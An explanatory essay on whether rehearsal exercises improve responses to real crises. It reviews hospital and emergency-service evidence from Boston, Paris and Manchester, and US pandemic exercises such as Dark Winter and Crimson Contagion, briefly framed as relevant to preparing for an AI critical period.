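# Whether rehearsal exercises improve responses to real crises

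## What rehearsal exercises are and how their effects are measured

A rehearsal exercise is a practice response to an emergency that has not happened. Hospitals rehearse train crashes and bombings, airlines rehearse engine failures, armies rehearse battles, and nuclear plants rehearse releases of radiation. Regulators often require these exercises. The National Health Service in England requires each hospital to run a communications exercise every six months, a desktop exercise every year, and a command-post exercise and a major live exercise every three years, according to *The role of emergency preparedness exercises in the response* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020).

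It is hard to establish whether rehearsal exercises improve the response to a real emergency. Crises are rare, so most organisations never face the event they practised for. Organisations that run many exercises also differ from those that do not in staff, money and habits, which would affect their response anyway. Most evaluations consist of asking participants, soon after the exercise, how they felt about it.

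Whether rehearsal improves responses to crises now matters outside the fields that produced the evidence. An AI critical period is the weeks or months around the arrival of AI systems able to do most AI research, when developers and governments must make serious decisions quickly. Those decisions might include whether to halt a training run, whom to warn about a dangerous capability, and who has the authority to do either. Nobody can practise in a real critical period beforehand, so anyone who proposes to prepare through exercises is assuming that rehearsal will help AI developers and ministries as people believe it has helped hospitals and armies.

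### Kinds of exercise

Suppose a town's emergency services want to prepare for a chlorine leak from a nearby rail tanker.

In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through their response without deploying anything. For example, a facilitator might tell a fire chief, a hospital duty manager and someone from a rail company that the wind has turned towards a school, and each explains what they would do next. The exercise need not run in real time, so an afternoon can cover two days of a crisis.

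A drill is repeated practice of one defined action, such as a school evacuation or nurses putting on protective suits.

A functional exercise tests command, communication and coordination in real time, without sending people or equipment into the field. Staff work in the actual control rooms and answer telephones, while ambulance dispatchers distribute simulated casualties among real hospitals.

In a full-scale exercise, several organisations deploy staff and equipment as they would in an emergency. Fire engines might drive to a railway siding where volunteers with painted burns lie beside the track, while a hospital puts up its decontamination tent. *Use of Simulation in Full-Scale Exercises for Response to Disasters* (Pek, Quah and colleagues, 2023) reviewed exercises of this kind, and those with reported participant numbers involved between 102 and 990 people.

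A war game puts players against an opponent or a changing scenario and shows them the consequences of their decisions. In a game set in a rail yard, one team might play the emergency services and another the saboteurs, who have opened the valve on one tanker and will attack a second if the police leave it unguarded. Armies do the same in field exercises with an opposing force, which is a unit trained and equipped to fight as the enemy. In this example, that unit would occupy and defend the rail yard.

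Any of these can be scenario-specific, covering only chlorine, or all-hazards, covering the alerting, command and public information that the town would need just as much in a flood.

Regulators and reviewers apply exercise labels inconsistently. British rules counted the Emergo Train System, a Swedish-style whiteboard simulation in which symbols stand for patients, staff and ambulances, as a live exercise for almost a decade but have not since 2016, according to Ratwatte, Skryabina and colleagues in *Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System (ETS)*. The review by Pek and colleagues classifies one Iranian exercise with 990 participants as full-scale, while Mahdi, Jafri and colleagues (2023) classify it as functional in *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)*. Two studies with the same label may therefore have tested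 rather different things.

An exercise can help in two separate ways. People may learn something and use it in a real event, which researchers call transfer. The exercise may also expose a fault that the organisation then repairs. This repair is called a corrective action, and it usually follows the advice of an after-action report, a written account of what went well and badly. For example, a nurse who has put on a protective suit ten times in exercises may be quicker during a real chlorine release. If a hospital discovers during an exercise that its decontamination tent has no working water supply, it can fix the supply, which will also benefit staff who never took part. *Learning From Simulating Mass Casualty Events* (Ledbury, Glasgow and Tallach, 2022) warns that staff who only pretend to fetch a key or turn on the tent's water may find in a real event that they do not know how.

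### Four levels of evidence

Most researchers in this field sort their evidence with a scheme that Donald Kirkpatrick, an American writer on workplace training, first published in 1959. Its four levels are reaction, learning, behaviour and results.

Reaction is what participants thought of the exercise. They fill in a form at the end of the day, which trainers call a "Happy Sheet", according to the review *Simulation in Regional Anaesthesia*. Perhaps nine in ten write that the day was useful and that they feel more confident. The form is appealing largely because it costs almost nothing.

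Learning is what participants know or can do after an exercise that they didn't know or couldn't do before. The hospital might test its nurses on the decontamination procedure in February and again in April, or time how long the team takes to get the first patient through the tent. Several recent reviewers split this level because passing a written test is different from performing well in an exercise. Saouli, AlRahma and colleagues (2026), in *Technology-enhanced training for prehospital mass-casualty incident preparedness*, use the label "applied learning" for performance during an exercise, measured against an outside standard.

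Behaviour is what people do differently at work. Evidence of it would need a real leak and a record of the response, such as radio logs showing that crews approached from upwind, as they had practised, or that a triage officer was in post within minutes. Results are what changed for the people the response was meant to protect, such as fewer deaths or fewer hospital staff poisoned by fumes from patients' clothing.

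A good result at one level does not guarantee a good result at another. A participant can enjoy an exercise and learn nothing, and a well-drilled team can respond correctly to a storm that kills people before the team arrives. Confidence is an especially poor guide because good and misleading exercises would both raise it. *Training Nurses for Disasters*, a systematic review of courses and simulations, reports that among 150 Turkish nursing students who took a disaster module, the share who rated themselves confident rose from 23.3% to 88%.

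### The missing comparison

Even a perfect record of how the town's responders handled the October leak could not show how they would have handled it without the March exercise.

Write Y₁ for how well they respond having exercised, and Y₀ for how well they would have responded without it. The effect of the exercise is Y₁ − Y₀, and nobody can observe both. What a researcher can sometimes observe is a gap between towns that exercised and towns that did not, and that gap mixes two things:

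observed gap = effect of the exercise + head start

The head start is the difference in Y₀ between the two groups, or how much better the exercised towns would have done even without the exercise. If it is large, an exercise that has no effect will appear effective.

Medical researchers usually assign treatments at random, so that neither group has a head start on average. A randomised trial of exercises would produce little data because crises are rare. Suppose that 100 hospitals joined such a trial, that half of them ran exercises, and that each had a one-in-fifty chance of a mass-casualty event in any year. After five years the researchers could expect ten events, about five in each group, all of different kinds and sizes. By then many of the staff who took part in the exercises would have left, and others would have lost the skill through lack of use. Ledbury and colleagues looked for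 randomised trials of mass-casualty simulations and found none. They call the advantage in real situations "almost impossible to quantify".

Studies without random assignment often have the same few confounders. One is experience, since a fire service that has dealt with three real leaks probably contains the sort of people who organise exercises, and would handle a fourth leak well even without exercises. Another is resources, because a hospital with a full-time emergency planner and some slack in its rota can both run exercises and cope with a crisis. Luck matters a great deal when there is only one event to study. A leak at shift change, for example, happens when twice the usual staff are in the building. Hindsight also distorts the evidence, because after a response that went well, people credit the exercise that resembled the event and don't count the exercises that resembled no real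 event.

Comparing staff who had taken part in an exercise with staff who had not, in the same event, removes some of this. But those who chose to attend may differ from those who did not, and the answers can still be subjective. The 2020 study of the Manchester Arena bombing by Skryabina and colleagues makes this comparison mainly through staff's own perceptions of their training, roles and performance.

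Where no fair comparison exists, a specific action in the real event can still be useful evidence if it was not part of ordinary practice and the exercise had introduced it. For example, if the tent's water supply works in October because somebody found the fault during the March exercise and replaced a valve, an evaluator can check each step that led from the exercise to the result. An evaluator can't do this with a hospital chief executive's later claim that the exercise made everybody calmer.

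### What the systematic reviews found

In the broadest survey of health exercises, *What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?* (2017), Skryabina, Reedy and colleagues searched four medical databases and analysed 86 studies, 65 of them from the United States. Immediately after an exercise, participants consistently knew more about plans and procedures, felt more competent, and better understood their own and their partners' roles. Organisations most often reported that they had found gaps in their plans. Skryabina and colleagues could not say whether these gains last or improve the response to an emergency, because only a few of the studies reported long-term effects on people's work or on a real response.

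Later reviewers have searched narrower areas more thoroughly, but their findings are much the same. Ledbury and colleagues searched three databases for simulations of mass-casualty events that hospitals and ambulance services had run in their own workplaces between 1989 and 2019. They screened 6,883 titles, read 83 papers in full and kept 22. Nineteen of the 22 described live exercises, and most of the findings came from participants. Only 13 papers (59%) reported any action that the organisation had taken or planned as a result, and the reviewers complained that people treat the exercise as the end point. They also suspect publication bias, with good reason. Half of the scenarios involved chemical, biological, nuclear or explosive hazards, which hospitals seldom meet, and large, dramatic exercises seem more likely to reach the journals than small yearly ones.

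The weaknesses that this review found in simulations (communication, unclear roles, shortage of equipment, bottlenecks in patient flow) are largely the ones that come up after real disasters. Ledbury and colleagues take this overlap as support for simulation, since it suggests that exercises find the right problems. Skryabina and colleagues (2020) conclude from similar repetition that organisations often fail to turn lessons into improvements. Both can be true, but the second is more worrying for anyone paying for the exercises.

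Mahdi and colleagues' review is the broadest and the least reliable. They selected 29 of 16,766 papers, on subjects ranging from hospital drills to a disaster course for American high-school students. Questionnaires were among the most common means of evaluation. Mahdi and colleagues write that there is "no doubt" that simulation exercises are an excellent tool, but later that there is no evidence of any long-term effect on preparedness. They also state that most exercises worldwide are tabletop exercises, although drills and live exercises dominate their own table of studies. The review does include a rare randomised trial, by Aluisio and colleagues, with 60 nursing trainees in India. Trainees who learned from case discussions did better than those who took part in simulation exercises. The trial tested both groups with multiple-choice questions, which favour people who have studied cases,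 so it provides little evidence about responses to a real emergency. It does show that an exercise can do worse than a cheaper alternative, which a before-and-after test of one group cannot detect.

Full-scale exercises are the most realistic and the most expensive, but the evidence on them is limited. Pek and colleagues screened 5,488 articles published from 2001 to 2021 and found 20 that qualified, all of them observational. Fifteen measured learning and seven measured reaction. Only one, by Lenz and colleagues, measured behaviour and results. It studied the response to the shooting at the STEM School in Highlands Ranch, Colorado, which happened six months after a full-scale exercise, and looked at how responders performed their tasks, how long they took, and how many patients died. A single event cannot separate the effect of the exercise from other factors that affected those responders.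 Pek and colleagues nonetheless describe simulation as "generally effective", meaning that the individual papers reported it to be. They also found that only five of the 20 papers described a debriefing, where much of the learning ought to happen.

The newest reviews use finer categories and reach the same conclusion. *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness* (Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 studies of tabletop exercises for ambulance crews and others who treat casualties before hospital. Ten measured reaction, ten learning and eight performance inside the exercise, while the reviewers classed two as measuring behaviour and three as measuring results. Saouli and colleagues sorted studies of training with virtual reality and other technology in the same way. Of 25 completed studies, 14 measured performance within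 the training, one measured behaviour at work, and none measured results for an organisation. Even the one study of behaviour may not have observed real events, because the review also counts what people do in a simulation as behaviour when real events are too rare.

The quality of the underlying studies does not make up for the small numbers. Ratwatte and colleagues examined 36 studies of live and Emergo-type exercises. Of these, 17 relied on observation or debriefs, only six compared participants before and after, and five gave no information about their evaluation methods. In *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025), ten of the 15 studies evaluated a single exercise, and in many of them the people who had designed the exercise supplied the reflections on how it went. Chambers and colleagues call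 the effect on real emergencies an underdeveloped area of research. Adding the reviews together to get a larger sample would count some studies twice, since the same Iranian, Italian and Taiwanese exercises appear in both Pek's and Mahdi's.

Formal research has established that people come out of exercises better informed and more confident, but very little about what they do in a crisis. People who have had to judge anyway whether exercises help have reached four different conclusions.

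- Practice carries over: many clinicians who have treated the victims of attacks, and Skryabina and colleagues in their Manchester study, hold that staff respond better because they have recently rehearsed something similar.
- Warnings go unheeded: critics of pandemic planning hold that exercises find the faults and institutions leave them in place, and *The Effectiveness of Table-Top Exercises in Improving Pandemic Crisis Preparedness* accordingly makes the value of an exercise depend on whether anyone carries out its recommendations.
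- Exercises produce false confidence: sceptics of emergency planning, among them the sociologist Lee Clarke, hold that a successful rehearsal can persuade an organisation and the public that it could manage a disaster which it could not.
- Relationships are the lasting product: some disaster researchers, and many participants in tabletop exercises, hold that the scenario matters less than the fact that people who will need one another in a crisis have already met.

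## The case that practice carries over: hospitals in Boston, Paris and Manchester

People who think practice carries over to real emergencies usually cite attacks that came soon after an exercise. Most of their evidence comes from doctors and planners who took part in the response. *Pre-hospital management of mass casualty civilian shootings*, a systematic review, collects several of these accounts. Writers on the 2007 shooting at Virginia Tech, an American university, credited its low death rate to joint planning and training by local services since September 2001. Before a workplace shooting in Minneapolis in 2012, responders had taken a 12-hour course of tabletop exercises and walk-through scenarios with replica weapons, and they reported triaging and evacuating patients with unprecedented efficiency. *The San Bernardino, California, Terror Attack* (Lee, Walters and colleagues, 2016) describes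 two hospitals that treated most of the severely injured after a 2015 attack, and calls their earlier disaster drills invaluable.

The best-known cases are Boston, Paris and Manchester. None of the hospitals' accounts compares the responders with others who had not practised, and researchers attempted a comparison only in Manchester. A hospital whose response went badly also has less reason to publish an account.

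### Boston, 2013

On 15 April 2013 two bombs exploded near the finish line of the Boston Marathon, killing three people and wounding more than 260. Every patient who reached a hospital alive survived, although some lost limbs. The city's emergency services had rehearsed attacks for years, including in Urban Shield, a large regional exercise that Boston held in 2011 and 2012.

The best argument for crediting the exercises is that ambulance crews spread the wounded among the city's main hospitals, so no emergency department received more than it could treat. Crews often drive to the nearest hospital unless a dispatcher directs them elsewhere, and the dispatcher has to know how many patients each hospital can take. Dispatchers practise tracking this capacity and directing crews in functional exercises.

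But Boston also had several advantages that had nothing to do with Urban Shield. The bombs went off at 2.49 pm, shortly before many hospital staff changed shift, so two sets of nurses and doctors were available. It was a public holiday in Massachusetts, and surgeons had fewer planned operations. Doctors, nurses and ambulances were already at a medical tent for runners near the finish line. Several trauma centres of the highest American grade were a short drive away. Another city with these advantages might have saved as many patients without any exercises.

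The survival figure also excludes people who died at the scene, so it depends partly on how badly the bombs hurt people and how quickly bystanders stopped the bleeding. Nor does it show what, if anything, dispatchers or surgeons did because of Urban Shield.

*Education and training as a key enabler of successful patient care*, a German review of published accounts of terrorist attacks, names Boston, Paris and the 2016 attack in Nice as the main sources of recommendations on training. Of the 369 statements the reviewers extracted, 47 concerned education and training, the second most common subject. But a team that had trained too little would also recommend more training, so the recommendations are weak evidence that earlier exercises had worked. The reviewers found usable literature on only 6.24% of the attacks, and these are unlikely to be typical, since clinicians probably write more about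 attacks in cities with large teaching hospitals.

### Paris, 2015

On the evening of Friday 13 November 2015, three bombs exploded around the Stade de France, a stadium just outside Paris. Gunmen attacked four other places in the city and held hundreds of people hostage in a theatre. The attackers killed at least 130 people and injured more than 250.

On the morning of the Paris attacks, the ambulance service had practised its response to an attack with other agencies. According to *Pre-hospital management of mass casualty civilian shootings*, clinicians considered these exercises a key factor in the success of the treatment. People who organise exercises often cite Paris because of this coincidence.

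There was no time to rewrite a plan or order more stretchers between the morning exercise and the evening attacks, so corrective action played almost no part. Any benefit had to come from what participants remembered, and they would have forgotten very little in a few hours. The benefit would have been greatest for the dispatchers and ambulance commanders who took part, and small for surgeons who did not.

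The evidence on survival comes mostly from surgeons. *Paris terrorist attack* (2016), an account from the six trauma centres that took most of the unstable patients, reports that everything went "relatively well" in all six and that fewer than 2% of patients died in hospital. The clinicians say they had to adapt their admission procedures quickly and call training crucial for future attacks, but they don't trace any decision back to that morning's exercise.

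The exercise also left some important decisions unsettled. Philippe, Brahic and colleagues (2016) wrote *French Ministry of Health's response to Paris attacks of 13 November 2015* on behalf of the ministry and the Paris emergency services. Months after the attacks, they were still asking whether commanders should trigger their plans after the first attack or the second, and how to know when the attacks had ended so that they could release staff. Commanders could have practised both decisions in an exercise with several attack sites.

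Paris also had recent experience. Gunmen had attacked the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* and a kosher supermarket that January, and the emergency services had ten months to think about another attack. They probably rehearsed in November because they expected one, and that expectation would also have led them to prepare in other ways. The exercise plausibly made the dispatchers faster, but nobody has measured whether it did.

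### Manchester's two exercises

In March 2017 health services in Greater Manchester held two exercises to test a new plan for distributing casualties among hospitals. Without such a plan, ambulance controllers have to telephone hospitals during the emergency to ask how many patients each can take. The new plan fixed these numbers in advance, so crews could leave for a hospital at once and the hospital would know roughly how many patients to expect and with what injuries.

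Exercise Elsa, a tabletop exercise on 22 March, brought together 108 people from the region's health organisations, mostly tactical and strategic commanders. They discussed two simultaneous incidents with about 400 casualties, including children and people with burns.

Exercise Socrates, an operational exercise on 29 March, ran in real time and used the Emergo whiteboard system. In the scenario, a suicide bomber and gunmen attacked Manchester airport and injured 187 people. Ambulance staff distributed the casualties under the new plan. Hospital teams received information about each patient as they would in a real emergency, then practised triage and planned care.

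On 22 May 2017, at 10.31 pm, a suicide bomber attacked the Manchester Arena as a crowd of 14,000 was leaving a concert. He killed 22 people. The Manchester Arena Inquiry (2022), chaired by the retired judge Sir John Saunders, cites a police estimate that he physically injured another 237 people, 111 of whom needed hospital treatment.

The health services used the distribution plan although it was still a draft. Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, interviewed 21 people who had responded, 13 of whom had attended at least one of the exercises. One interviewee explained the decision to use the draft: "That decision wouldn't have been taken had we not got confidence in the results." The results came from the Socrates exercise, which had shown that hospitals could manage the planned numbers in the first two hours. Another interviewee said the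 numbers in the exercise were very similar to those on the night.

Interviewees named other things that they did differently:

- One hospital moved patients through in a single direction, an arrangement that came out of the exercise, and kept injured parents and children together.
- A responder involved in choosing who went to surgery kept theatre space free for head injuries, having learned to do so in the exercise. "I am very clear that I behaved differently that night," this person said.
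- Someone responsible for blood supplies said that staff had fixed several simple faults after the exercise, so on the night they could concentrate on getting blood to patients.

This is the best evidence in any of the three cities that practice carries over. Each example is a specific action, with a reason to think that ordinary practice would have been different. The examples also show that exercises can help in different ways. The theatre list is an example of transfer, and the blood supplies are an example of corrective action. For the distribution plan, Socrates supplied information that gave commanders grounds to trust a draft they did not yet trust. That benefit does not depend on anyone remembering a skill, and it extended to staff who had never heard of Socrates.

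But interviewees were giving their own views of why the response went as it did, months after an event whose handling made many of them proud. Four of the paper's strongest quotations come from the one interviewee who explained the decision to use the plan. Skryabina and colleagues did not check the accounts against ambulance logs, theatre records or patients' scan times.

Several interviewees thought it mattered that the exercises were recent. One said it was all still "fresh in our heads". Another panicked for a couple of minutes, found an action card listing the tasks of the role, and then worked "like clockwork", but did not know whether this would have happened six months after the exercise. The hospitals may therefore have benefited from happening to hold exercises shortly before the crises, which planners cannot count on.

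### What the survey of Manchester staff measured

Skryabina and colleagues also surveyed health staff between August and December 2017. They received 86 responses, 79 from people who had responded to the Arena bombing and seven from people who had responded to that year's attacks in London. Thirty-six respondents had taken part in a recent exercise and 50 had not. The two groups were similar in years of experience (8.6 on average against 9.4) and in the number of major incidents they had dealt with before (3.4 against 2.6).

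The researchers compared the groups on 18 perceptions of their training, roles, equipment and performance. Only one differed by more than chance would explain, as this selection of results shows. For answers given as averages, higher is better.

| Perception | Exercised (36) | Not exercised (50) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own training | 3.61 | 3.06 | 0.001 |
| Own response | 4.06 | 3.94 | 0.514 |
| Main role was clear | 92% | 90% | 0.793 |
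| Organisation's command and coordination | 4.33 | 4.30 | 0.858 |
| Organisation's internal communication | 3.86 | 4.00 | 0.489 |
| Organisation's external communication | 3.42 | 3.64 | 0.411 |

The difference in training is unlikely to be due to chance. Its F statistic, which compares the variation between the groups with the variation within them, was 10.82, while a value near 1 would be expected if the groups did not differ. With 18 comparisons, about one would pass the usual threshold of p = 0.05 by chance, but this difference, with a p-value of 0.001, remains significant after correcting for that.

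The difference is hard to interpret. People who had recently been trained rated their training more highly, but they did not rate their own performance noticeably higher and were no clearer about their roles. Staff who had not taken part in an exercise gave their organisations slightly better marks for communication, though chance could easily account for that.

The answers about the major incident plan show the same thing. Among those who answered these questions, 89% of the exercised group had practised their plan in the previous three years, against 46% of the others. Yet 79% of each group said they had followed the plan during the response, and 93% of the exercised group found it useful, against 92% of the others. Exercised staff were better at seeing the plan's limitations and understanding how their organisation would address them. This did not visibly help during the response, though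 it may help in the next emergency.

These null results may understate the effect of the exercises, because staff who had exercised worked beside staff who had not, and helped them. One interviewee recalled colleagues saying they were glad to have someone there who knew what to do. If the exercises improved the whole hospital, through better plans and calmer colleagues, both groups would have improved and comparing them would miss that shared benefit. A comparison with hospitals in a region that had held no exercises would avoid this problem, but no such region had the same attack.

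Skryabina and colleagues also asked whether the exercise had made a difference to people's ability to respond. Among Socrates participants, 24 of 28 (86%) said it had, against 5 of 13 (38%) for Elsa. These numbers are too small to show whether operational exercises work better than tabletop ones, and the two groups are hard to compare. Elsa was mainly for commanders, while most survey respondents were operational staff, and eight people attended both exercises and appear in both figures. Only five respondents had attended Elsa alone, and two of them said it helped.

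The paper concludes that it provides "strong objective evidence" that exercises improved the response. But the evidence is not objective, because it consists entirely of people's reports about themselves. The respondents also chose to answer, and people who found an exercise useful may have been more willing to do so. Five of the 21 interviewees worked in emergency planning, so arranging and defending exercises was part of their job, and no junior doctors took part. Three of the paper's five authors worked in Public Health England's emergency response department when the exercises took place, although they did not help deliver them.

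The survey's scale is also unclear. Skryabina and colleagues attribute the lack of differences partly to a four-point scale, which may be too coarse for experienced staff, but several of their reported averages are above four.

The paper deserves more credit than these faults suggest, because its interviews identify decisions that someone could still check. If ambulance and hospital records showed that crews followed the new plan and left the scene without waiting for hospitals to answer the phone, the claim about the plan would be well supported. For now, there is good evidence that Socrates led commanders to adopt the plan, moderate evidence that individual clinicians made better decisions, and no evidence on whether any patients survived as a result.

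### Police, fire and ambulance services on the same night

About three-quarters of the survey's respondents (64 of 86) worked for acute hospital trusts. The Arena Inquiry also examined the police, fire and ambulance services, and was much harsher. Saunders wrote that their performance was "far below the standard it should have been", as reported in Police Professional's *Inquiry criticises failures of emergency services on night of Manchester bombing*.

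Many of the police failures centred on Inspector Dale Sexton, who was the force duty officer that night, the inspector who takes initial command of a major incident. Police Professional's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response ‘overburdened by number of tasks’* (2022) summarises what Saunders found. Sexton did not declare a major incident, and his colleagues did not correct this until nearly 1 am. He did declare Operation Plato, the prearranged response to a roaming armed terrorist, after false reports of gunfire. But he did not tell the fire and ambulance services, who needed to know which areas were safe to enter. Within 26 minutes of the explosion he was difficult to reach by telephone.

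In May 2016, a year before the bombing, the emergency services simulated a terrorist attack at the Trafford Centre, a large shopping centre, in Exercise Winchester Accord. Greater Manchester Police's force duty officer could not keep up in that exercise either, particularly in the early stages. Saunders called the exercise a "significant missed opportunity" to plan a better response. Later that year, a police inspector from the national inspectorate warned an assistant chief constable in person that the duty officer would have too much to do in a Plato incident and that the force needed to act urgently. *Manchester Arena bombing inquiry* (Ng, 2021) dates this warning to about six months before the attack.

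The fire service repeated its failure even more closely. Firefighters reached the simulated attack an hour and a half late, and the real one more than two hours after the blast, according to The Independent's *Manchester Arena inquiry*. Michael Lawlor, a fire officer who took part in Winchester Accord, concluded at the time that the police concentrated on neutralising the attackers and gave too little thought to what the other services needed. Counter Terror Business' *Manchester terrorism training exercise 'quite a disaster'* also reports his evidence that the fire and ambulance services had expected police commanders to call them during the exercise, and that the services had not communicated smoothly.

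Sexton disputed the explanation. He told the Inquiry that he had not been overwhelmed and had deliberately not told the other services about Plato because he feared they would keep responders out of the foyer where the bomb had exploded. If he was right, a lighter workload would not have solved the problem, because he would still have distrusted the other services' rules. An exercise could have revealed that disagreement, but only if participants had played out the decision and discussed it afterwards. Saunders rejected Sexton's account and found that he "simply had too much to do".

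The ambulance service is a harder case for both sides of the argument because it had taken part in Socrates. It sent too few paramedics into the foyer and did not use available stretchers to carry people out. Lucy Jarvis, a survivor who later had a 14-hour operation, waited two hours on the floor of the adjoining railway station before staff raised her priority and took her to an ambulance. The distribution plan specified where crews should take her, but it did not help them get her off the floor. Because the patients in Socrates were only symbols, the exercise could test how many casualties each hospital should receive but not whether enough people would be there to carry them.

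Part of the delay came from a shortage of ambulance service vehicles ready to deploy, which no rehearsal would have fixed. HSJ's *Inquiry into Manchester Arena bombing calls for review of capacity* reports that only seven of the service's 319 vehicles available that night could deploy immediately. Experts told the Inquiry that the same would almost certainly happen elsewhere in the country.

People may have died because of these failures. Saunders ruled that 20 of the 22 victims had injuries they could not have survived, according to Garden Court North Chambers' *Second Manchester Arena Inquiry report heavily criticises emergency services’ response*. He found that John Atkinson could have survived with an adequate response, and he could not rule out that eight-year-old Saffie-Rose Roussos would have lived with the best treatment.

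Hospital staff in Manchester reported that exercises had helped them that night, while the police repeated mistakes from their own exercises. The hospitals had used Socrates to test a plan and had acted on the result within two months. The police had watched a duty officer struggle with too many tasks, then gave another officer, Sexton, the same job a year later. More practice might have made Sexton quicker, but the remedy was to give some of his tasks to other people. Stephen Watson, the chief constable when the Inquiry reported, admitted in a statement published by Greater Manchester Police that the force "did not act upon learning from previous exercises" that could have reduced the burden.

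Some of the remedies were quick and inexpensive. In the same month as the bombing, the region's fire control room changed its instructions so that a fire commander would go to the scene automatically, and the three services set up a shared radio channel that their control rooms test three times a day. In June they added a dedicated telephone line to the force duty officer. Greater Manchester Fire and Rescue Service lists all these changes among its improvements since the attack. The Winchester Accord exercise had given the services reason to make them a year earlier.

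## The case that warnings go unheeded: pandemic exercises before Covid-19

American and British governments had almost two decades to act on the lessons of their pandemic exercises, compared with a year for Greater Manchester's emergency services after Winchester Accord. Critics of pandemic planning attribute the response to Covid-19 to the governments' failure to act, and conclude that holding more exercises achieves little unless institutions fix known faults.

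In *Biodefense* (2021), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 74 exercises between 2009 and 2019 in which at least two federal departments or agencies rehearsed for a biological emergency. Its auditors also read 19 reports on exercises and real outbreaks from those years and found 155 weaknesses that involved more than one department. About two-thirds concerned coordinating the response or sharing information, and the same problems came up again during Covid-19.

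### Dark Winter and the smallpox vaccine

On 22 and 23 June 2001, former senior officials met at Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington, to play the National Security Council in a simulated smallpox attack. The Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense Strategies ran the exercise, called Dark Winter, with three other institutes. Sam Nunn, a former senator, played the president, and Frank Keating, the governor of Oklahoma, played himself.

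In the scenario, terrorists release smallpox in three states, and the government has about 12 million doses of vaccine. After two scripted weeks there are 16,000 cases in 25 states, 1,000 people have died, and the vaccine is running out. The organisers concluded that leaders did not understand biological attacks, that hospitals had no spare capacity, and that governors and the federal government would quarrel over who controlled the response. They had also assumed that each early patient would infect ten others, which many epidemiologists thought too high, so the vaccine shortage was partly a result of how the exercise was scripted.

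People often credit Dark Winter with the large American stockpile of smallpox vaccine, and the timing is consistent with that. Nunn described the exercise to Congress in July 2001, and according to later press accounts, people who had worked on it briefed Vice-President Dick Cheney that September. In the autumn the government set out to buy enough vaccine for every American, and in November it ordered 155 million doses from one manufacturer.

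The US government had already ordered 40 million doses of smallpox vaccine in 2000, before the Dark Winter exercise. The attacks of 11 September 2001 and the anthrax letters, which killed five people that autumn, would have pushed any government to buy more. Dark Winter may help to explain why the government spent so heavily on smallpox just after an anthrax attack, though officials also feared that Iraq had kept stocks of the virus. The only evidence is the sequence of events and the recollections of people involved. It moderately supports the claim that the exercise directed officials' attention, and weakly supports the claim that it caused the later purchase.

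Presidential attention did not guarantee a response from health workers either. In December 2002 President George W. Bush announced a plan to vaccinate about half a million troops against smallpox and to offer the vaccine to a similar number of health workers. Fewer than 40,000 civilian health workers accepted.

### Clade X

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, several of whose founders had run Dark Winter, held the Clade X exercise in Washington on 15 May 2018. The players were mostly former officials, including former Senate majority leader Tom Daschle and Julie Gerberding, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In the scenario, an extremist group released an engineered virus that spread as easily as a common respiratory infection and was as deadly as Nipah, a rare and very dangerous virus. The scenario ended after about 20 months, with no vaccine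 and about 150 million people dead worldwide.

The organisers recommended that the United States learn to produce vaccines and drugs for a new pathogen within months, strengthen public health departments, and plan how to use every hospital in a catastrophe. Nobody had to respond, because almost none of the players held the office they were playing. Two months later Anthony Fauci, who led the government's infectious disease institute, said officials could speed up vaccines if they committed effort and resources to it, according to Good Morning America's *Government watchdog group warned of 'fragmented' response to a pandemic in 2018*. American regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccine in December 2020, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome. The exercise probably deserves little credit, because researchers had been working on the underlying technology since long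 before Clade X. Its assumptions about vaccines were also too pessimistic for this virus.

### Crimson Contagion

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran Crimson Contagion, a series of exercises, from January to August 2019. It began with a tabletop exercise for the department's own staff, followed by another with Chicago and Illinois in April and a federal seminar in May. It ended with a functional exercise from 13 to 16 August. Twelve states, 15 Native American tribes, 74 local or regional health organisations, 87 hospitals and 19 federal bodies took part in the August exercise, according to HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020).

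In the scenario, tourists in China catch a new strain of H7N9 influenza and carry it home. American doctors first detect it in Chicago. Participants started the exercise at a point 47 days later in the scenario, when forecasters expect 110 million Americans to fall ill and 586,000 to die.

The public learned of the results in March 2020 through a draft from the previous October marked "not to be disclosed". *Before Virus Outbreak, a Cascade of Warnings Went Unheeded*, a New York Times article republished by Pulse Uganda, describes the draft. HHS released the final version in September 2020, after a freedom of information request. Three of its findings are worth comparing with what happened in 2020.

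HHS estimated that it would need more than $10 billion as soon as it identified a new pandemic strain, but its emergency fund was nearly empty and Congress often took two months or more to provide extra money. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had a large disaster fund, but could use it only if the president declared an emergency or disaster under the Stafford Act. That law does not list pandemics among major disasters, and HHS thought a nationwide declaration unlikely.

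HHS correctly predicted the shortage but misjudged where the delay would come. The first American case of Covid-19 was confirmed on 20 January 2020, but the White House did not ask Congress for emergency money until 24 February, five weeks later. Congress approved $8.3 billion, and President Donald Trump signed the bill on 6 March, 11 days after the request. A week later he declared the nationwide emergency that HHS had thought unlikely. The exercise could not test the delay before the request because the emergency had already been declared in its script.

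Federal plans made HHS the lead agency in a pandemic, with FEMA in support. Some players took this to mean that HHS led everything, while others thought it led only the medical response and FEMA managed the wider consequences. HHS also had no power to assign tasks to other departments or pay them for the work. The two agencies sent separate briefings to the White House, so senior officials were unsure which to rely on. Their computer systems could not exchange information, so staff at one desk copied requests by hand from FEMA's system into HHS's, then copied the replies back.

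The confusion returned within months. GAO found that when the first evacuation flight from Wuhan reached its quarantine facility, HHS's own agencies were unsure who was in charge. On 19 March HHS handed its operational task forces to FEMA, which later reported difficulty fitting them into its coordination centre. The exercise had therefore identified a real weakness but had rehearsed an arrangement that the government abandoned. HHS officials told GAO that past exercises had assumed FEMA would not lead, because of the same reading of the Stafford Act. Officials from two states complained that their exercises had never prepared them for FEMA's role.

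During the exercise, states had no standard form for requesting ventilators, masks and antiviral drugs from HHS. They sent what the department called "essay-style requests", which left federal staff unsure what they wanted. Many requests went unacknowledged, so states sent them again, and the duplicates caused further delays. At least one state asked for its full allocation of ventilators and vaccine. HHS refused based on its own assessment, and the state was unprepared for this because it believed the supplies were already its own.

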